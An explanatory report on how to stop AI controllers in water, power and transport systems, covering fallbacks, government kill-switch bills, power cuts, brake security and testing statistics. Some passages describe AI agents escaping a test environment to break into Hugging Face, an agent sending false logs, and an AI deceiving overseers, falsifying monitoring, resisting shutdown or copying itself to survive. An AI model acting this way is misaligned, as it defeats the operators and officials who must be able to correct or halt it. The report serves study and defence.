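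A central coordinator could limit simultaneous stops by allowing only ten of a hundred stations to disconnect their AI at once. But the coordinator needs a working network, which may fail in the same emergency, and a station that is refused permission stays under the AI's control even though its brake has detected a possible fault. It is safer to make simultaneous stops less likely. The company could run two different AI models with different detectors, each at half the stations, and install updates at five stations before the other 95. A fault in one model would then stop at most 50 stations. The company would have to test and maintain two systems, and both might still fail in some of the same situations if engineers trained them on the same records.

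A simpler option is for the fleet operator to stop its cars early and in an orderly way. If Waymo had told its cars to park as soon as the traffic lights failed across several districts, fewer would have been waiting in junctions. But the same policy would have meant lost fares and stranded customers even in outages that lasted only five minutes.

A car could ask for remote confirmation, wait ten seconds, and, if no answer comes, either cross the intersection carefully or pull over out of traffic. A person would still check its requests on ordinary days, but some doubtful decisions would go unchecked when the queue is long. This would happen during emergencies, when streets are darker and pedestrians less predictable. Pulling over is the more cautious default, provided the car can find a space where it doesn't block anyone.

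Grids can use the same approach for voltage. The Iberian panel recommends switching in shunt reactors automatically rather than manually. EPRI reports that France already does this with about half of its comparable equipment. During a seven-second fault in Sweden, 35 such devices switched in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. Many automatic devices acting at once can therefore steady a grid if each one pushes the voltage back towards normal.

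At the pumping stations, the local fallback is the old controller, which takes over without a technician or a network. The water would therefore keep running even if a heatwave tripped all hundred brakes. But the old controllers all follow the same simple rule, and if the AI had let the tanks run low while waiting for cheap electricity, a hundred pumps might start together. At 200 kW each, they would suddenly add 20 MW of demand to a grid already strained by the heat. A random delay of up to half an hour before each pump starts would spread the load, as long as every tank holds enough water to last through the delay.

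## Stops imposed from outside: suppliers, governments and attackers

If a hundred pumping stations depend on one supplier's AI, the supplier can stop it at every station at once, even if no brake has detected a fault. A government could order the supplier to do so, and an attacker might forge the order. These are outside stops, which someone other than the infrastructure operator imposes. Most of the evidence about them consists of statutes, bills and legal analyses of what these would allow. The evidence also includes one actual withdrawal of AI models at a government's demand and one well-documented attack on a chemical plant's safety controllers, which contained no AI.

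### Six places to halt an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent chooses the set points at the imaginary pumping station. Its program runs on the water company's server and sends queries to a large model in the supplier's data centre. The table applies Perez's six halting sites, listed earlier under safe states, to this station.

| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | What can keep going |
|---|---|---|
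| The model | Model supplier | Set points the agent has already sent |
| The agent's connections to tools and equipment | Water company | The agent, which may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Water company or cloud provider | The model, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model supplier | The agent's program, with commands still in progress |
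| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls restrict buying them, not running them |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Pumps, valves and anything else the agent has already set in motion |

None of these halts closes a valve that the agent has opened. The water company's best option is the second, cutting the agent's connection to the pump, because it can do this without anyone else's help. A safety brake normally acts on that connection too.

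Many AI controllers are less spread out than this. A small trained model inside the local controller has its program, processor and power supply in one cabinet at the station. The supplier may have no way to stop it remotely, in which case ordering the supplier to stop it would achieve nothing.

When the AI does rely on a distant supplier, the harm from an outside stop depends largely on how the station responds to losing contact with the AI. Suppose the agent turns the pump off at 6 pm, when electricity is expensive, and has scheduled no restart because it normally decides that later. At 7 pm the supplier withdraws the model. If the local controller keeps following the last command, a 500-cubic-metre tank that was full at 6 pm and supplies 60 cubic metres an hour will run dry at about 2:20 am. A watchdog timer would treat the loss of contact as a fault and return the pump to the old controller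 within seconds.

Some researchers want to build the stop into the processors, which would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing a licence. Perez points out that this reverses the default, because the AI stops unless someone acts to keep it running. That would help if an operator refused to stop its AI. But a fault in the licensing service could shut down the AI at every station in the same hour, so the design would be fail-safe only for utilities that can manage without the AI.

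Legal duties do not always fall on whoever controls these sites. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. A pump manufacturer could therefore become legally responsible for an AI whose model only another company can switch off. The original provider must cooperate, but Perez notes that the Act requires this cooperation for proving compliance before sale, not for stopping the system later.

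### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public. A version with some safeguards lifted, Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from both models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

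The government pointed to a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter that blocked the bypass. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

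The order targeted only some users, but all of them lost access. A supplier that cannot separate its customers by nationality at short notice may also be unable to maintain service for the few that use it to run pumps. The 90 minutes would also be too short for a utility whose fallback requires a site visit. At two hours a visit, including the drive, its technicians would not finish work at even one station in that time.

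Infrastructure providers with access to Mythos 5 lost it, but Perez reports no interruption to electricity, water or transport. Little direct effect was to be expected, for three reasons. Defenders valued Mythos 5 for finding software vulnerabilities, so losing it was more likely to delay repairs than to shut down equipment. "Infrastructure providers" may also include companies that run computer networks rather than water systems. The new models had been out for only three days, too short a time for most organisations to come to depend on them. The episode is good evidence of how fast and how broadly a supplier-level stop can take effect, but weak evidence of how one would affect a utility that had used the same model for years.

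Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The Commerce Department had used export-control powers, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners and include no procedure for removing an AI from a running service.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a procedure on 23 July 2026. US Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

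Those thresholds exclude most of the AI controllers described so far. A controller trained in a simulator of one gas plant costs far less than $100 million to develop. The bill would matter to a utility mainly if it used an agent built on one of the largest general-purpose models, and even then the duties would fall on the supplier.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. The table shows what each measure might mean for an agent at the pumping station.

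| Measure in the bill | Possible effect at the pumping station |
|---|---|
| Slow the model or reduce its computing power | Commands arrive late and may be based on old readings |
| Disable one capability | The agent might still answer questions but no longer send set points |
| Suspend the model or shut it down | New commands stop, while queued ones may continue |
| Move to an earlier version | Commands continue, from a version the company may not have tested with its present equipment |
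| Move to a backup system | The old controller takes over, if the company has kept it |

Slowing an AI's replies is the mildest measure, but it can be the most awkward for closed-loop control. In the treatment-works tank described earlier, the water rises 1 cm a second at full inflow. If a command to close the valve arrives 30 seconds late, the water rises another 30 cm, which is half the room that the backup needs to prevent an overflow. Disconnecting the AI would be safer than letting it respond slowly, so the utility's own brake should trip when replies are late as well as when they stop.

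#### When the government could step in

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the AI down;
- unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the AI of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
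- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

One listed example of the last is an AI that acts against its developer's or operator's instructions "in a context relating to critical infrastructure". This trigger has no minimum amount of damage, so the government could act before any damage occurs. It also leaves a lot to interpretation. If an operator asks for four metres of water in a tank and the agent fills it to 4.2, the agent has disobeyed an instruction, but it may have made an ordinary mistake rather than pursued a goal of its own. An order must at least be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out shutting down a national service for such a small error.

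The company itself would carry out the order. Anadolu Agency explains that the bill would not give officials direct access to developers' servers or create a universal switch. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

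This process is too slow to protect a single pump, but it would help stop the same fault from spreading, because a supplier that learns of a dangerous error at one waterworks can stop the model at all the others.

#### Backup systems and the cost of stopping

The bill's provision for transferring to a backup would help infrastructure most, but it is also one of the weakest. The Secretary must consider requiring a transfer but may decide against it. The backup a water company needs is usually a conventional controller in the company's own station, which a model supplier does not own or maintain. The supplier could offer an earlier version of the model, but that version may have the same fault.

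California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the training run, the model and every derivative they controlled, and to state beforehand under what conditions they would do so. When carrying out a shutdown, they would have had to consider the risk that it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances.

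The AI Kill Switch Act instead makes the government responsible for weighing disruption. Read literally, though, the Act requires the Secretary to consider it only when writing the general rules. An emergency order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the Act doesn't separately require the Secretary to consider who depends on the AI. A sensible official would do so anyway, but a supplier facing a fine of $20 million a day would have little reason to delay complying while a utility got its backup running.

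Under either approach, suppliers and officials still cannot see the tank. Utilities could tell a supplier in advance which accounts control equipment and how much warning each needs. An attacker could also use that list, so the supplier would have to protect it carefully.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission a power that resembles an outside stop. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez classifies this as a power over a model's presence on the market, not an emergency procedure for systems already in operation.

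### The bills in Congress and the arguments over them

None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

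Two other proposals share the name AI Emergency Button Act. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy tried on 16 September to pass his version by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. His objection blocked fast passage but did not formally defeat the bill. Representative Tom Kean Jr, another Republican, introduced a House version eight days later. There is no record of either bill advancing since. Kennedy's bill would let the companies decide when to use the switch, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order them to use it.

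A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Restricting development would not necessarily stop a model that a utility already uses.

The new Congress may be more receptive to mandatory kill switches. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for them in both parties, but says the timing is uncertain because different parties control Congress and the White House. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

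Supporters argue that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, so somebody needs clear authority to stop it. An incident that OpenAI disclosed two days earlier directly prompted Lieu and Moran's bill. Agents built on OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill might not have covered that incident, because the break-in began during structured testing.

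The incident also shows that a shutdown order only works if officials know whom to send it to. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents, according to Perez. During those four days, officials would not have known which company to order to stop. If an unidentified agent attacked a waterworks, officials would have the same problem, and the waterworks would have to rely on its own defences.

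Critics doubt that the government would use the power well. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the power is more likely to cause new problems than to stop an intrusion in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and stop trying to do better. He also fears that the government could abuse a switch over a technology people use to communicate, and that American developers would be at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, whom American law does not bind. Paul objected in the Senate that a broad mandate could cover search engines and the software doctors use to prescribe drugs.

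The $100 million and $500 million thresholds address part of Paul's objection, though he was objecting to Kennedy's bill, not Lieu's. Even with the thresholds, one order could still disrupt many dependent services. The worry about a false baseline is serious for infrastructure, because a utility might cite the supplier's kill switch as a reason not to build its own brake, even though the supplier's switch cannot detect rising pressure in a main.

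Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio raised the same concern, telling ITPro that suddenly losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight, though he also thinks clear rules would make organisations more willing to adopt AI. Few organisations seem ready to stop even their own agents. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. The figure is only a rough indication, because Kiteworks sells data-security products and the respondents were not specifically from utilities.

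### Why cutting the electricity is a weak backstop

The last resort for stopping an AI system is to pull the plug. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that US officials could not do this both quickly and lawfully. The paper analyses law and institutions and does not report a trial.

One account describes six escalating responses: detection, voluntary disconnection from networks, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by the data centre's operator, compelled disconnection from networks, and disconnection from the electricity grid. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise response.

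Cutting power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI running on hardware that officials can identify. In the paper's example, a medium-sized company licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while sending its owner false logs. The model's original developer cannot shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

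Officials would then face several obstacles:

- **Finding the computers.** Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to see.
- **Backup power.** On-site supplies kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.
- **Legal authority.** If the companies involved will not act, the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time.
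- **Copies elsewhere.** An agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can issue an order would survive the power cut.

The second obstacle is backup power. In 2024, about 60 data centres in Virginia left the grid together after a fault and switched to their backup equipment. The same equipment would take over if a government ordered the grid supply cut. To switch off such a building, someone would also have to stop its generators and batteries, which usually requires the cooperation of the people inside.

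Colgan and colleagues add that the failures may not be independent. A capable AI could deceive or pressure the people who would order a stop, falsify the monitoring they rely on, or compromise the computers that would carry out the order. They think current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to stop it.

Cutting power to a distant data centre has the same effect on a pumping station as withdrawing the model: the pump keeps following its last command. Cutting power at the station stops the pump but also cuts off the town's water. Disconnecting the AI's commands at the station is quicker than cutting power in either place, needs no court order and keeps the water running.

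### The brake as a target

An attacker might also use any means of stopping an AI remotely. They could disable a brake so that it misses a real danger, or trigger it to cause a shutdown. Triton, the malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the controllers of the plant's safety instrumented system.

The attackers reached the safety controllers through a workstation that engineers used to program them. The controllers had a physical key switch that was supposed to block program changes during normal operation, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

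Redundancy then limited the damage. The controllers had several processors that checked each other's programs, and shut the plant down when a check failed. A US indictment of an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, unsealed in March 2022, attributes two emergency shutdowns to the malware. Both were false trips, because the process itself was in no danger. If the malware had worked without a fault, the first sign of it might have been a missed trip during a real emergency.

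Triton did not involve AI, and a single case cannot show how common such attacks are. But it shows that people will try to corrupt a brake, and that a brake designed to be independent offers little protection if a programming connection stays open. An AI agent with access to a utility's engineering computers might find the same route, with or without an attacker directing it.

**Authentication** means checking that a command comes from the person or organisation it claims to come from. Perez adds that the system must verify whether the sender has authority to order that action. For example, a model supplier might have authority to disconnect its own AI from the pumping station but not to turn off the pump. Both checks should run outside the AI, because an AI that judges which stop commands are valid could reject valid ones or obey an impostor.

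Authentication can fail too, since attackers steal passwords and keys, so it is safer to limit what even a valid remote command can do. At the pumping station, a remote stop could be designed only to return control to the old controller, and not to cut the motor, change the pressure limit or reconnect the AI. Someone who stole the supplier's credentials could then waste some of the water company's electricity, but could not cut off the town's water. If the same command stopped the pumps, one stolen key could shut down all hundred stations.

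**Separation** keeps the brake's programs and limits out of reach of the AI and the networks it uses, as with backup controllers. The computers that maintenance staff use must also be kept separate, as the Triton attack showed. Engineers should connect these computers to the brake only when a change is due, turn the key back afterwards, and compare the installed program with an approved copy.

**Local control** lets people at the site stop the AI when the network is down or under attack. Perez proposes that suppliers fit AI-controlled equipment with a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. Omitting authentication makes the control faster to use but could invite vandalism in a public place. Vandalism would do little harm if the control only hands the equipment to a working backup, but letting any passer-by cut power to a pump that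 supplies a hospital would be unwise.

Authentication and local control can conflict. In the first minutes of an emergency, a strict check might lock out an engineer whose card has expired, while a lax one might let in an intruder. A utility can reduce the conflict by making the AI easy to remove and hard to restore, which is also sensible for restarts.

### A minimum service that works without AI

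Suppliers can go bankrupt, governments can issue sudden orders and attackers can forge such orders, so a utility cannot prevent every outside stop. Perez therefore proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the people they serve a duty to keep essential services running when AI is interrupted. They would have to provide a defined minimum rather than the usual level of service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Each sector would have its own rules for that minimum.

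He finds no such duty in existing law. The North American grid's cybersecurity standards require plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them, but not the ability to deliver electricity without AI. The AI laws and bills do not require that ability either; the closest provision was a shutdown section that Montana's legislators removed.

The duty would cost some utilities almost nothing. At the pumping station, the old controller can supply the whole town, though the electricity costs more. The duty would be much harder to meet for a service designed around AI from the start. A treatment works might deliver 1,000 cubic metres an hour under its AI but only 600 under conventional control. If the town needs 400 for drinking, sanitation, the hospital and a reserve for fires, the works meets its minimum, although people may have to stop watering their gardens. If the town grows and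 these essential needs reach 650, the works can no longer meet them under conventional control, but nobody will notice while the AI is running.

If some grids come to rely on AI to coordinate millions of batteries and heaters, they may have no conventional fallback. The minimum service might then have to be a rota that gives each district a few hours of power in turn. A regulator could reasonably conclude that such a grid should not depend so heavily on AI, and it costs much less to decide this before the grid is built.

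The minimum must also last through a long outage. A tank that holds eight hours of water covers a brief fault, but Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A utility that relies on an outside model should be able to run without it for at least several weeks, with enough trained staff to cover every shift. Perez would also require the authority that orders the stop to have a plan for working without the AI it is about to switch off.

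## What tests and incident records show

The imaginary pumping station faces about two real dangers a year, so a utility that waits for emergencies to show whether its brake works will learn slowly and perhaps suffer serious damage. Testing is faster, and the methods range from a simulation on a laptop to disconnecting the AI while it runs the real plant. More realistic tests find faults that a simulation misses, but they cost more, carry more risk and cover fewer situations. Engineers have used most of these methods on conventional equipment for decades but have much less experience using them on AI controllers.

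### Six ways to test a brake

In a simulation, the AI, the brake and the plant are all software. Engineers can run thousands of emergencies overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage at a real plant, and find a threshold that is too loose or a monitor that switches too late. They will not find a rusted switch or a sticking valve unless someone has included it in the simulation.

A simulation also overstates how well a brake works when both rely on the same assumptions. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested a gate that tries out each proposed command on a model of a small power grid before releasing it. In 500 simulated attacks, the gate released none of the 421 unsafe commands. But Rafy had used the same model to decide which commands were unsafe, and acknowledges that the result shows only that the gate follows its own rules. When the power lines' true capacity was 20% lower than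 the model assumed, the gate accepted 30% of unsafe commands.

In **fault injection**, engineers deliberately break something, for example by freezing the level reading, delaying a message or crashing the AI's program, and check that the brake still works. They can do this in a simulation or on real equipment. Either way, they find only the weaknesses they think to look for.

Errors in a utility's records are easy to overlook. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) added such errors to the records of a simulated local grid with many solar plants. Power travels on three separate conductors, called phases, and in one test the records listed a solar plant on the wrong phase. A conventional safety check that relied on those records approved 42% of the requests for extra solar output that would have pushed the voltage too high. A redesigned check, which compared the grid model with customers'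 meter readings and tried part of each change first, still approved 12% of such requests.

Some tests connect the actual controller and brake to a simulated plant. The hardware sits on a test bench, where a computer sends it the electrical signals that sensors would send and calculates how the plant would respond to its commands. These tests can reveal a slow processor, a wrongly wired terminal or a watchdog timer that expires too soon. They cannot detect faults in equipment that is not on the bench, such as a seized valve at the station.

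A utility can test an AI without giving it control of the plant. The AI receives live readings and issues commands, but those commands go only to a log while the old controller runs the plant. If the brake's trigger is also connected to the log, the utility can count false alarms on ordinary days, a number that no simulation predicts well.

The weakness of this method is that the AI's commands have no effect. If the AI would pump too little every night to save money, the old controller still fills the tank, so the AI never has to deal with the shortage it would have caused the next morning. The method also doesn't test the handover, because the AI has no control to hand over.

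In a proof test, staff apply real pressure to the pressure switch and check that the motor stops. This finds a rusted switch, but not a programming error that only a different input would trigger. Many proof tests are also incomplete. For example, if staff only send a test signal to the brake's logic, they learn nothing about the switch.

The cost of an incomplete test is larger than it looks. Take the switch from the redundancy example, with 10⁻⁶ hidden faults an hour and a yearly test. Suppose the test can reveal 80% of those faults, and the other 20% stay hidden until the utility replaces the switch after 20 years. The average probability of a missed trip is then

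0.8 × (10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 + 0.2 × (10⁻⁶ × 175,200)/2 ≈ 0.0035 + 0.0175 = 0.021.

That is one demand in 48, compared with one in 230 if the test found everything.

In a **live shutdown drill**, staff disconnect the AI while it is running the plant and watch the old controller take over. Only a drill tests the equipment, the programs and the people together. It can reveal that the old controller still has last year's set points, that the AI's queued commands keep arriving after it is disconnected, or that nobody on the night shift knows how to run the station.

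Utilities will sensibly hold drills on quiet days, with a full tank and extra staff, so a successful drill is weak evidence that the brake would work during a fire at 3 am. Drills can also cause accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. A drill needs its own limits and someone with the authority to call it off.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

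If a brake misses each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after *n* tests with no failure, the utility can be 95% confident that the brake misses fewer than 3/*n* of its demands, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

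| Claim: at most one missed trip in | Clean demands needed | Time at two real demands a year | Time at ten staged tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 15 years | 3 days |
| 100 | 300 | 150 years | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 years | 8 years |

One failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the utility would need roughly 4,700 demands to support the claim of one in 1,000. It can't discard a failed series and repeat the test until one is clean, because a brake that misses exactly one demand in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row and will eventually do so with enough attempts.

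The same rule applies to false trips. After three years without one, the utility can be 95% confident that the average rate is below one a year. A hundred stations running the trigger without authority to act would collect three station-years of data in 11 days. But data from 11 mild days in May would be weak evidence of the false-trip rate during a heatwave.

A bound on the failure rate calculated from test counts holds only if the test demands resemble real ones and occur in the same proportions. Testing a brake on three thousand sudden pressure rises doesn't show whether it will respond to slow ones. Similarly, a car that correctly ignores a steel plate in the official braking test may still brake for the shadow of a bridge.

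### Littlewood and Strigini on very high reliability

The target for critical airliner controls is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a 1993 paper by the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that nobody could know before the aircraft flew whether a program met that target. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

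If an engineer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then observes *n* demands without a failure, the probability that the next *m* will also pass without a failure is roughly *n*/(*n* + *m*). After 3,000 demands without a failure, the chance of another 3,000 is therefore about even, and the chance of another 30,000 is about 9%.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Such evidence includes good development practice, past success with similar products, several different versions of the program, and a proof that it is correct. Nobody has measured how much good practice improves reliability at that level, different versions can share mistakes, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

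Airliners with computerised controls have since flown for a very long time with few such failures. This is consistent with the argument, because a program can be extremely reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it in advance.

A utility's target can be much less strict than one failure in a billion hours, and a separate brake makes that target easier to check. If danger arises twice a year and the brake misses it one time in 1,000, the pumping station would have an accident about once in 500 years. To demonstrate that rate by testing the whole system, the utility would need 1,500 accident-free years. If it tests the parts separately, it needs a few years of records to show how often danger arises and 3,000 staged tests to show how often the brake misses it. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the brake doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the AI, which is another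 reason to give the brake its own sensors.

### Why retraining can void earlier tests

Retraining a neural network can change its response to any sensor reading, so the cautious assumption is that the retrained AI is a new controller with no test record. By contrast, fixing an error in an ordinary program changes a few known lines, and engineers can work out which functions depend on them.

Tests of an unchanged brake can also lose their value when the AI is retrained, because a different AI causes different emergencies. Suppose the brake passed 3,000 tests, 2,900 with fast pressure rises and 100 with slow ones, in proportion to what the old AI tended to cause. After retraining, half of the emergencies are slow rises. The utility has only 100 tests of that kind, so it can conclude only that the brake misses fewer than 3% of slow rises. The upper bound on the brake's overall failure rate increases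 from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

Some evidence remains valid after the AI changes, because a pressure switch rusts at the same rate whatever the AI does, and the safety proof for a Simplex monitor doesn't depend on assumptions about the controller it guards. The utility would still have to repeat the simulated emergencies, the period without authority and the drill. It can save work by keeping a library of past emergencies to replay after each change, but if engineers also use that library for training, good results on it no longer count as evidence.

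With language models, a supplier may replace the model or a utility may edit its instructions without thinking of either change as retraining. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) replayed 149 recorded sessions of hostile messages to teams of AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room, using each of four models in turn to run the team. The plant lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model. These overall rates were similar, but a third of the sessions led to this failure with at least one model, and none did with all four. A safeguard that protected one model could make another fail more often.

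Even the wording of a language model's instructions can affect its performance. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models control the pumps of a simulated sewer network, then replaced parts of their instructions with synonyms. Performance changed for all four models tested. For the steadiest model, the standard deviation of performance was 4.8% of the average. A test record should therefore specify the exact model and instructions as well as the brake.

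### Tests of AI agents on simulated infrastructure

Many researchers now connect AI to simulated grids, waterworks and railways, but few measure what happens when control is taken away from the AI. A search of recent preprints, with one query each for power, water and rail, found no test that timed a handover or counted how often a backup then kept the plant within its limits. Three queries can easily miss relevant work, and companies may have unpublished test results.

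The most useful results are about blocking a bad command, which is only part of what a brake does. In November 2026 Xia had three Claude models decide on requests for more solar output. They could approve a request in full or in part, reject it, or escalate it to a human operator. Falsified data from the solar plants made unsafe requests look safe. A simple script that trusted the data approved every unsafe request. The models usually compared the data with customers' meters, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit.

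Xia gives an upper bound of 2.1% for the models' failure rate, slightly higher than the rule of three gives. But the 174 requests came from only 29 situations, each presented to three models under two kinds of false data. If the same situations are easy for all three models, the evidence is closer to 29 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%.

A note in the data saying that no check was necessary led two of the three models to approve a total of three unsafe requests. A gate outside the models' control blocked all three. Across the whole experiment, the gate removed seven violations and added none. The models were so cautious that they released only 68% to 76% of the safe solar output, while the gate with the trusting script released 96%.

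Xia then offered the gate to two of the models as a tool. They used it in at least 93% of cases without being told to, and making the check compulsory did not reduce violations. The smallest model, Haiku, broke the limit in 10 of 164 unsafe cases when the check was voluntary and in 12 when it was compulsory. The gate had wrongly approved nearly all of these, mostly because of errors in the records. Once an AI reliably consults its checker, the checker's wrong approvals limit how safe the AI can be, so a utility most needs to measure those.

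These experiments presented one decision at a time on a static snapshot of the grid, and had no operator to receive an escalated request. Rafy's gate also refers blocked commands to a person or a separately certified controller, and does nothing in the meantime. Doing nothing is safe if the grid is healthy, but if a line is already overloaded, the test would have to continue until someone relieved the overload to show whether waiting was safe.

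The sewer study has an actual fallback. Its AI reads official weather warnings and starts the pumps before the rain arrives. A final check compares each action with the operating rules, and if an action fails this check, the existing level-based rules run the pumps instead. In a simulation of a city in eastern China using ten real rainstorms, the system cut flooding and sewer overflow by 69% to 91% compared with the old rules alone. This large reduction shows how well the system performed in storms, but not whether the fallback is reliable. Testing the fallback would mean feeding the AI a false warning, letting it empty or fill the storage tanks at the wrong time, and then checking whether the system could recover under the old rules.

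Drinking-water simulations tend to assume the fallback works. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) used data from a German supplier to schedule pumps around electricity prices, with an optimisation program rather than a language model as the controller. Its normal minimum tank level leaves enough water for about an hour of unusually high demand with every pump stopped. That is a sensible way to allow time for an intervention, but the simulation uses a fixed policy in place of operators, so it can't show whether real ones would act within the hour. In *WaterAdmin* (2026), AI agents manage a simulated network of 97 nodes, but the simulator's built-in rules control the pumps at the storage tanks, the equipment most like the pumping station's.

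Simulators also make recovery look easier than it is. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes AI agents that try a plan on a copy of the grid and restore the earlier state if the plan makes things worse. This is a good way to screen plans, but an operator cannot undo the overflow of a real tank. In the grid simulations of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a run ends when the grid collapses, so the simulations do not test restarting it.

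*Effects of Social Interactions in Self-Organising Railway Traffic Management* (2026) simulated trains that negotiate their own schedules on a 60 km Italian line, under ten kinds of disruption, to study how widely each train should coordinate with its neighbours. Researchers could use the same simulator to test a handover by stopping the negotiation halfway through a disruption and giving a human dispatcher the unresolved schedule.

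Standard benchmarks are less relevant because they mostly test engineering analysis. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on finding dangerous combinations of equipment failures and supporting their reports with evidence. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 families of task and checks answers with simplified programs rather than full simulators. Song and colleagues warn that research benchmarks in general fail to capture real-world complexity.

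Better test facilities exist. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, which lets utilities change one element at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, or make a scenario harder until the model fails. Stormbreaker would suit retesting well, though the announcement includes no results on stopping. Sandia National Laboratories has a project to test AI in simulated energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which qualified air traffic controllers can watch AI agents, question them, intervene and replay what happened. Researchers could use it to measure how long a person needs to take over safely.

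### Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents

Incident records cover what tests leave out, including faults that nobody thought to inject. The largest study of how AI systems stop or fail to stop is Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses run by a non-profit. He started with the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, set aside 80 to develop his method, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

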